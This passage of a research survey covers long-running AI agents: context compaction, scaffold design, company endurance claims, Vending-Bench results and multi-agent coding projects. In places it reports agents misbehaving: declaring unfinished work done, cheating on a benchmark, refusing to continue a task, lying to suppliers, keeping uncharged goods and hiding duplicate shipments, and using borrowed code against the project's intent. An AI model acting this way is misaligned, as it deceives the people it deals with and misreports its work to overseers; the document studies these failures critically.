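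Version-control software, usually Git, provides a more exact record. Each time the agent commits its work, Git stores the state of the project with a short message. In a new session, the agent can read the messages, see what changed, and restore an earlier version if a recent edit broke something. But the record won't show why the agent rejected another design unless the agent wrote that down.

### Starting again from the files

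Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, explains why compaction alone was not enough. Given only a brief request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Claude Opus 4.5 would try to build everything at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the program to work again. Later in a project, a new session might see that much of the program already existed and declare the job done.

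Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the rest. An "initializer" agent expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai clone, and marks them all as failing. It also writes a startup script and a progress file, and makes the first Git commit. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), an account of a talk by two Anthropic employees, sets out what each later session does:

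1. It finds the project folder and reads the progress file.
2. It starts the program and runs a quick test to check that it still works.
3. It chooses one feature that is still marked as failing.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, the scaffold starts another session with an empty context.

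The list prevents a session from treating a large amount of code as a finished product. Working on one feature at a time limits how much a session can leave half done. However, later sessions may carry out any bad design decisions that the initializer put in the list.

### What a lost detail does later

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its first attempts. The researchers interrupted one successful run of each task 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised the history in about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. Summaries by Claude Opus 5 gave the best result, 68.5%.

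The test was harsh because the agent had only as many steps left as the successful run had needed, so some attempts might have failed even without compaction. The coding histories were also very short. At the earliest interruption, when no ordinary scaffold would compact them, they averaged 2,300 tokens, which left room for a summary of only about 230 tokens.

The difference between search and coding tasks is more informative than the average:

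| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, current files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Late in a coding task, most of the work is already in the files. An agent with the current files and no memory finished 71.9% of the tasks interrupted at 75%, and adding a summary raised that to 86.1%. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so the later it loses that history, the more work it loses.

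In one search task, the agent had to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the interruption, it found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fitted some of the clues but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent rejected this school, kept searching, and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa. But GLM 5.3 Flash headed its summary "Answer Identified", and the agent that received it submitted the wrong girls' school two steps later. Several models recorded the doubt about the name. Agents using their summaries searched for longer, but most settled on another school that didn't fit.

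The agent had also been adding "gold rush town" to its searches, although the question never mentioned a gold rush. All twelve summaries repeated the phrase as if it were one of the clues. A summary that leaves nothing out can therefore still do harm by presenting a guess as a fact.

Omissions usually cause a different problem, which is repeated work. Among failed runs, the rate of repeating finished work was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary left out something critical. A summary can also add useful information. In another search, GPT-5.6-Sol's summary linked two earlier results that the agent had not connected, and the agent then confirmed the answer in three rounds.

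Salle and colleagues found that rules were especially likely to be lost. ProgramBench's instructions forbid copying the original program, using the internet, or basing the new program on the old one. Although the model had been prompted to keep constraints in its summaries, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. At that rate, the 24-hour agent in the earlier example would lose nearly all of its rules by the end of the day.

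The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from the half-built program which features the user wants, but not that the user wanted one folder left untouched. The lost instructions did not explain the cheating the researchers saw in ProgramBench, because it began before the first compaction.

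### Comparing the methods

Anthropic tested two of these methods in 2025 on its own set of search tasks. Deleting old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and adding a tool for keeping notes in files raised the gain to 39%. In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, deletion reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the context window. Anthropic was testing its own product, and deletion should help most on search tasks because they return long pages of results.

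The independent results are less impressive. Salle and colleagues used the scaffold OpenCode to compare an ordinary summary by the agent's own model with four variations. The variations deleted old tool results, saved a full copy of the history to a file, removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, or had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. None clearly beat the ordinary summary. All five methods kept the agent from running out of room in its context window, which may explain why deletion added so little here.

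A compaction method that works for one model may not suit another. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, having Haiku write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6. Saving the full history, which should have made compaction harmless, also lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score, to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

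*You don't need long context* also reports that frequent compaction reduces leading models' accuracy little or not at all. On long programming tasks, performance did not collapse even when the agent could take at most one action before each new context. Salle and colleagues give a plausible reason for such results: benchmarks have a fixed goal, involve no user and leave the work in files, so an agent can recover most of what it forgets. Benchmarks probably understate the harm compaction does in sessions where a person keeps adding instructions.

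Busch and colleagues gave the model two tools and one paragraph of guidance, and let it decide when to compact its context. Claude Opus 5.5 did this three or four times in a long session, each time after completing a task, and kept its context below 80,000 tokens. It succeeded about as often as in Claude Code and cost 34% less than in Claude Code's cheapest setting. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote such long summaries that a session of 212 requests cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 in Codex. Claude Haiku 5.5 never compacted its context.

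In these sessions, the agents remembered almost every fact that the researchers had planted and usually obeyed the standing rules. One of the planted rules, to end every reply with a certain code, may explain the apparent conflict with the ProgramBench results. Each reply that ended with the code would have reminded the agent of the rule, whereas obeying a ban on copying produces no such reminder.

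*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction. Codex automatically compacts the model's session near the limit, and repeats this until the task is complete. OpenAI reported internal runs of more than 24 hours. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting and had also improved it in other ways. Most SWE-bench tasks are also too short to test compaction properly.

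GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the same line, was the most sensitive to compaction of the models Salle and colleagues tested. It scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it began at 160,000. The test used OpenCode, while Codex has its own way of compacting. If OpenAI trained this model for compaction too, the skill may depend partly on the method used in training.

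### When a newer model makes the scaffold unnecessary

Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early when its context seemed to be running out, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, reports that compaction didn't fix the problem but resets did. A reset starts a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, so Anthropic removed the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction.

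Anthropic's accounts differ on when this happened. The speakers in the AI Engineer talk said that Opus 4.5 had the habit and Opus 4.6 did not. The March article and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* both attribute it to Sonnet 4.5, so the earlier date is more likely. Opus 4.5 still needed other help, so Anthropic kept a planner to expand the user's request, had the builder work on one feature at a time in "sprints", and added an evaluator to test each feature in a browser.

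With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints as well, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without them. Anthropic had first tried removing many parts at once, but it couldn't match the original results or tell which parts mattered, so it began removing them one at a time. The engineering was careful, but Anthropic judged the changes on a few applications, not in a controlled experiment.

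Better evidence comes from runs of different models in the same setup. In *Agent Harness Design*, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on the search benchmark BrowseComp regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of this improvement must come from better searching, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that letting a model work longer helps little unless it can make use of the extra room. Instructions can become unnecessary too. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and that adding examples to such prompts was no longer good practice for its latest models.

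A scaffold that compensates for a model's habit is therefore likely to become less useful when the next model lacks that habit, while one that supplies something a better model would still need, such as a record of decisions or an independent test, should last longer. Anthropic kept the shared files through all these changes. It also kept the evaluator, though only as a check at the end, and found it unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably but still useful for harder ones. When Opus 4.6 built a music-production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound.

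## Single agents working for hours: company reports and endurance tests

In 2025, AI companies began to advertise how long a single agent could work. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May, it reported that the model had programmed for seven hours at the Japanese company Rakuten. Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* describes the run more fully. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported more than seven hours for GPT-5-Codex. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported more than 30 hours. Anthropic said the model had spent that time building an entire application, according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). In November, OpenAI claimed more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

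The 2026 runs in the table come from two outside tests, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In Andon Labs' test, the main agents could also start subagents.

| Model and date | Task | Wall-clock time | Output | Human involvement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Add a feature to a large open-source library | 7 hours | Code whose results closely matched a reference | "Occasional guidance" from an engineer | Rakuten and Anthropic |
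| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | "Large, complex tasks" | More than 7 hours | "A successful implementation" | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Build an application | More than 30 hours | An entire application | "Minimal oversight" | Anthropic, through Nolan |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Not stated | More than 24 hours | "A successful result" | Not stated | OpenAI |
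| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Grow a small app business | 24 hours | Five more users, no new revenue | A prompt and accounts at the start | Bottleneck Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, late 2026 | Start profitable businesses | 77 hours | 12 sales from 15 businesses, all at a loss | None allowed | Andon Labs |

The table leaves out two claims of apparently longer runs by Fable 5.2 because they involved teams of agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that this took 1,000 agents, and that an eight-day project to build an operating system took more than 1,000.

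### What the companies published

Rakuten's is the best documented of the four company claims. The engineer Kenta Naruse asked Claude Code to extend a library called vLLM so that it could extract activation vectors, which are numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The new code's results matched those of a reference method to 99.9%. Anthropic lists this among its key results as "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications", which is a much broader claim. In the same list, Anthropic calls the job refactoring, which normally means reorganising code without changing what it does, although Naruse had asked for a new feature. Anthropic also mentions that vLLM has 12.5 million lines of code, but doesn't say how many the agent changed.

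Gadget Review's *Claude 4 Coded Seven Hours Straight* described the model as "running independently". Naruse wrote no code during those hours but gave "occasional guidance". If that guidance came every half hour, the seven-hour run was 14 half-hour turns. Anthropic published neither a log nor a count of the interventions, so outsiders can't tell how long the agent worked between them.

OpenAI disclosed less about the seven-hour runs of GPT-5-Codex, which it saw "during testing" on tasks it didn't name. It did publish figures on its own employees' use of the model. In the tenth of turns with the most generated tokens, GPT-5-Codex spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing code. In the tenth with the fewest, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. OpenAI had trained the model on work such as building whole projects and large refactors, which probably taught it to put more effort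 into big jobs and less into small ones.

The evidence in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one sentence about "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" and a customer's statement that the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding". Neither identifies the software. On the same day, Anthropic released tools for clearing old context and keeping notes, which it said would let agents run longer, so the increase from seven hours to 30 may have come partly from the scaffold. A 30-hour run probably also needed a scaffold that worked around Sonnet 4.5's "context anxiety".

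GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran for 24 hours in OpenAI's internal evaluations, but the company shared no details of the work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours*. OpenAI published a video of the model refactoring Codex's own code, but it had trimmed the video and sped it up, so viewers can't tell how much of the time the agent spent waiting.

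None of the four announcements gives the number of failed attempts, the time spent waiting or the number of restarts. If waiting for tests and code checks took as large a share of the time as it did for GLM-5.3 in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model would work for only 10 to 17 hours of a 24-hour run.

Less formal evidence also suggests that runs became longer. In the conference talk written up by AI Engineer, Andrew Wilson of Anthropic repeated a colleague's account that Claude Code's runs grew from roughly 20 minutes to days over its first year. This fits the trend in the announcements, but it is one Anthropic employee's recollection, repeated by another.

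### Why the longest run cannot give a success rate

One successful run proves that an agent can work for that long and succeed, but it gives almost no information about how often the agent would do so again. If an agent has a probability q of completing a day-long task, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With q = 2% and 200 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A company could therefore announce a successful 24-hour run whether its agent succeeded 2% or 90% of the time.

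The record also gets longer as people start more runs. Suppose that run lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, so longer runs are increasingly rare. The expected length of the longest of N runs is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N hours. This is about 5.2 hours for 100 runs and 9.8 hours for 10,000, so the record nearly doubles even though the agent is the same. A company with more users, or with more staff testing a new model before launch, will tend to have longer runs to report.

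Estimating a success rate requires choosing the tasks in advance and counting every attempt. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* does this for 30 programming tasks. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code solved 40% of them, with a range of 24% to 56% to allow for chance. The whole set took an average of 70.7 hours and cost $1,575, or about 2.4 hours and $52 per task. That is nearly six hours and $131 for each of the 12 tasks solved.

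The same leaderboard measures how close each attempt came to a complete solution. The average was 80.9%, so many of the failed attempts must have been mostly complete. An announcement of the model's longest success would include none of this.

### Vending-Bench

The company claims mostly concern programming tasks with a definite end. Another way to test endurance is to give an agent simple work that never finishes and see when it goes wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does this by having agents run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, which tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses.

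The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers and orders by email, and GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about their products. Goods arrive a few days later. A subagent does the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and a tool lets the agent skip to the next morning. Sales depend on price, variety, weather, season and day of the week.

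A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours. The scaffold showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent could save unlimited notes. Backlund and Petersson scored each run by the agent's net worth, calculated as its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. They also had one person do the task for five hours through a chat window.

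| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (average) | Day memory filled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Still selling at day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
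| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked remaining stock and average daily sales, and noticed that more people bought drinks at weekends.

Most of the failures started when the agent tried to stock the machine too early. It told the subagent to do this on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, but the goods often came later that day, so the subagent reported an error. Trying again the next day would have solved the problem.

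In Sonnet's shortest run, by contrast, the agent failed to stock the machine, wrote to a non-existent executive team about a "critical system failure" and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, and the agent, which still had $476, reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the scaffold sent its standard reminder to continue, the agent refused, and it gave similar answers until the run ended hundreds of messages later.

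Other models failed differently after the same mistake. In one run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. By message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash had announced that its business had failed. At message 1,081, it noticed from the date of an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it went on to make some sales.

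### Whether a full memory caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day each model stopped selling and the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit. They concluded that longer inputs could not be the whole explanation.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on a single model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises from 0.167 to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are also identical for both net worth and units sold, so its figures may come from only one run. But even a correlation of 0.81 would not prove that full memories caused the failures. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day gets through more days before its memory fills, and also more days before it has taken enough steps to make a serious mistake.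 The day its memory fills and the day it fails would therefore rise together even if memory had nothing to do with the failures.

The timing of the failures is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history reached the limit and stopped growing. Agents limited to 10,000 tokens also got worse over time. In a comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

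Still, an agent can forget things without its input getting longer. Once the history is full, every new message pushes out an old one, which might contain an order. The agents could have kept notes to guard against this, but Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread any of them. Forgetting may have contributed to some failures, but it can't explain the most common one. An agent that acts on the morning of a delivery has usually remembered the date.

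The mistakes in the agent's history may have been a bigger problem than its length, as they were for the largest models in the running-total experiment. After Sonnet had written many messages about a crime, nearly everything in its 30,000 tokens of context would have been about that crime, and a model that continues the pattern will write another such message. Backlund and Petersson could have tested this explanation by deleting those messages and letting the agent continue, but they did not.

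### Later versions and current scores

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' second version of the test, simulates a full year, which the agent works through in 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives the agent better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the simulated year.

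In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro had just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*. By late September, the best score had almost doubled. The figures below come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
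|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

On Vending-Bench 2, the top models now use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year, with no sign of the decline that affected every model in 2025. Andon Labs reports that they also find good prices by negotiating or looking for better suppliers. For these models, the benchmark now tests trading more than endurance. That may be why Opus 5.5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 5, and why Fable 5.1 scored lower still, even though Anthropic recommends the Fable family for the hardest technical work.

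Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, roughly four times the best model's result. Nobody seems to have actually earned that amount, so it is a target rather than a human baseline like the one in the original test.

Some of the models' profits also came from dishonesty, so the score rewards some behaviour that a person hiring such an agent would not want. Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices. The competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

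GPT-6 Sol's year cost $104 in model usage fees, compared with $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $476 for Opus 5.5. Sol earned 93% of Astra's score for about an eighth of the price, so a longer or more expensive run isn't necessarily better.

### Twenty-four hours with a real business

In a simulated business, suppliers answer every morning and the agent doesn't have to find customers. Bottleneck Labs instead gave GPT-5.6 Sol a real business. The agent, which the researchers named Saul, took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. It had full control of a Mac mini, an email address, a bank account with $250, a payment card with another $100, and unlimited tokens. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

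Saul ran for 24 hours and made 1,129 tool calls, 908 of them in the command line. It read 320.7 million tokens, or about 284,000 for each tool call. GutCheck went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The balance fell from $350 to $250.50. (The article's title gives the loss as $447, which these balances don't explain.)

Saul began by listing the app's cash, users, revenue and subscriptions, then found parts of the code to improve and made several useful changes. It then concluded that its time was better spent finding customers, and did that for most of the remaining hours. Bot defences stopped it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta.

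After those attempts failed, Saul used a service that supplies people to test apps. It set up a $99.50 campaign of 50 testers to raise the number of users, and encouraged the testers to pay for the app. Saul then had trouble paying the service. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and when Saul tried the other card, it logged in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It tried a bank transfer and finally wrote to the testing service for instructions. The balance eventually fell by exactly $99.50, so the payment presumably went through. If any of the five new users were paid testers, the app's real growth was even smaller.

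Saul also sent repeated emails to people who had signed up to test early versions. In the last 12 hours, it changed the price six times, beginning with a yearly plan at $4.99 and ending with a free app. Its best marketing result came from asking for help from the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. He gave Saul permission to promote GutCheck on the group's forum, and when a bot check blocked Saul, he agreed to post the message himself.

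GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing for three of the 24 hours because Google Chrome had used up the computer's memory and the system froze until it restarted. Bottleneck Labs found no sign in the log that the agent had noticed. A claim that the agent "worked for 24 hours" would have included those three hours.

This run is poor evidence of how well agents can do business in general. It was a single run, with no comparison to show how many users the app would have gained if nobody had touched it. A day is also a short time to grow a business, and some of the obstacles were faults in the set-up. The bot checks would not have stopped a human marketer, but a human might not have earned much by the next day either. The account of what the agent did in its 24 hours is still much more detailed than any of the four company announcements.

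The results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, were similar. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned human help and unsolicited messages. Fable's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256.

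GPT-6.2 Astra won with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing for the 77 hours would have lost nothing and beaten all three models.

### Acting and making progress

An agent is active as long as it makes tool calls, but it makes progress only when those calls bring the goal closer or provide information it later uses. Wall-clock time, steps and tokens all measure activity, so they keep rising after progress has stopped.

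The final result doesn't settle the matter either. *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranked the least active model first. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents operate vending machines, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A better record would show the state of the work at regular intervals. In the original Vending-Bench, daily unit sales showed when a business had stalled, even if the agent was still sending emails. For Saul, an hourly chart of users would have been almost flat.

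Pressure to act does not guarantee progress, but removing it can make an agent do worse. When Backlund and Petersson set the daily fee to zero, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day. Saul had a deadline and responded to it with price cuts and paid testers.

Programming is easier in this respect because tests show within minutes whether a change has helped. Both of OpenAI's announcements describe an agent that repeatedly fixes failing tests. This quick feedback is probably one reason the longest successful runs of 2025 involved code. An agent looking for customers may wait days to learn whether an advertisement worked, and until then it has little evidence of which actions were useful.

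While a team of agents was building a compiler, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests "instead of making progress". To save context, they made the scaffold print progress reports only occasionally. They also added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something.

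A check on whether finished work was worth doing is harder to build into a scaffold. Rakuten, where Opus 4 ran for seven hours, now runs agents overnight with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that these agents close issues about ten times as fast, but that Rakuten's progress now depends more on a person reviewing the results and deciding what comes next.

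## Teams of agents working for days

Teams of agents carried out the longest runs reported in 2026. Early in the year, the software company Cursor ran up to 2,000 agents at once for about a week to build a web browser, and a researcher at Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler in two weeks. In August, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. All three projects were too large for one agent's context window, so the teams needed ways to divide the work and pass it from one agent to the next.

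### How a team outlasts its members

An agent working alone on a large project needs the goal, the plan and the details of its current task in the same context window. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's browser, thinks this is why long-running agents drift. They either concentrate on the details and lose track of the plan, or keep track of the plan and do worse on the details. In Cursor's design, a planner splits the goal into tasks and writes no code, while each worker gets one task and knows nothing about the rest. If a planner's share is too large, it passes parts to subplanners, which can divide them further in the same way. Lin suspects that teams benefit more from these smaller contexts than from working in parallel.

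The compiler project shows how small each share can be. According to Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents worked at a time, but the project took nearly 2,000 sessions. An average session therefore lasted less than three hours and wrote about 70,000 of the project's 140 million tokens. Carlini's scaffold replaced finished agents in a simple cycle:

1. The scaffold starts an agent in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with a standard prompt and no memory of earlier sessions.
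2. The agent reads the project's notes and picks a task.
3. It claims the task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git rejects the second claim and that agent has to pick another.
4. It does the work, combines its changes with those of the other agents and submits the result.
5. It deletes the claim, and the scaffold starts a new agent.

This team had no planner. Each agent usually took what seemed the next most obvious problem.

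A similar scheme failed at Cursor. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents tracked their tasks in one shared file and had to lock it before changing it. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then tried a method without locks, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's version may have worked better because each agent locked only its own task rather than the whole list. Carlini also had a newer model, and the compiler's failing tests gave the agents a list of things to do.

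### Cursor's browser

Cursor's first attempt at a browser used a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of its work and kept declaring success. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several team designs that also failed. In one, a lead agent had to plan, start workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim the project was complete. The final design divided those duties among planners and workers. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a report of its work and any concerns or discoveries, which the planner used to set further tasks.

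This team ran for about a week, made 10 million tool calls and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. If that many had worked all week, each would have averaged only one tool call every two minutes. Lin found that compiling the code (turning it into a runnable program) took up much of the agents' time. The team peaked at around 1,000 commits per hour but made fewer than 30,000 in total, an average of less than 180 per hour over the week. Cursor said it had used trillions of tokens but did not publish the cost.

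People could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. Between runs, Lin rewrote the instructions after finding that an early version of the browser had an architecture unsuited to a full browser. The agents also used existing software, including a library that lays out web pages, for parts of a browser they were supposed to build from scratch. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't said what existing software the agents could use.

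Critics questioned whether the browser worked at all. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), a blog post from 16 January, reported failing automatic builds and dozens of compiler errors. Three days later, after Cursor had made fixes, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) described a working build. In a demonstration on 22 January, the browser was slow but usable when loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. JavaScript was turned off because the agents hadn't finished that part.

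Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. The audit counted more than three million lines, perhaps because it included later work or borrowed code. Cursor had always called the browser an experiment, and Lin later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software". The week showed that a large team of agents could keep adding working parts to one program, but not that it could finish a browser.

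### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler is easier to test than a browser because testers can compare its output with an existing compiler's. Carlini's team of agents, working without internet access, wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

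At first the agents worked in parallel by fixing different failing tests. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the randomly chosen files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Different agents could now find different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

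The "almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair. Carlini wrote none of the compiler but kept improving its tests. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes.

The compiler also had serious gaps. It needed GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower code than GCC with none. Carlini tried to fix several of these problems and mostly failed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

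Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This suggests that the model mattered a great deal, although Carlini was also improving the tests.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has led a project to formalize this one since 2024, with funding until 2029.

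The Claude team used Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The proof assumes that a counterexample exists and uses it to construct a certain elliptic curve. Results by Wiles, Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and others then imply that another mathematical object exists, but that object is known not to exist. Lean's library, Mathlib, lacked much of the theory behind these results, so the agents had to formalize that theory too.

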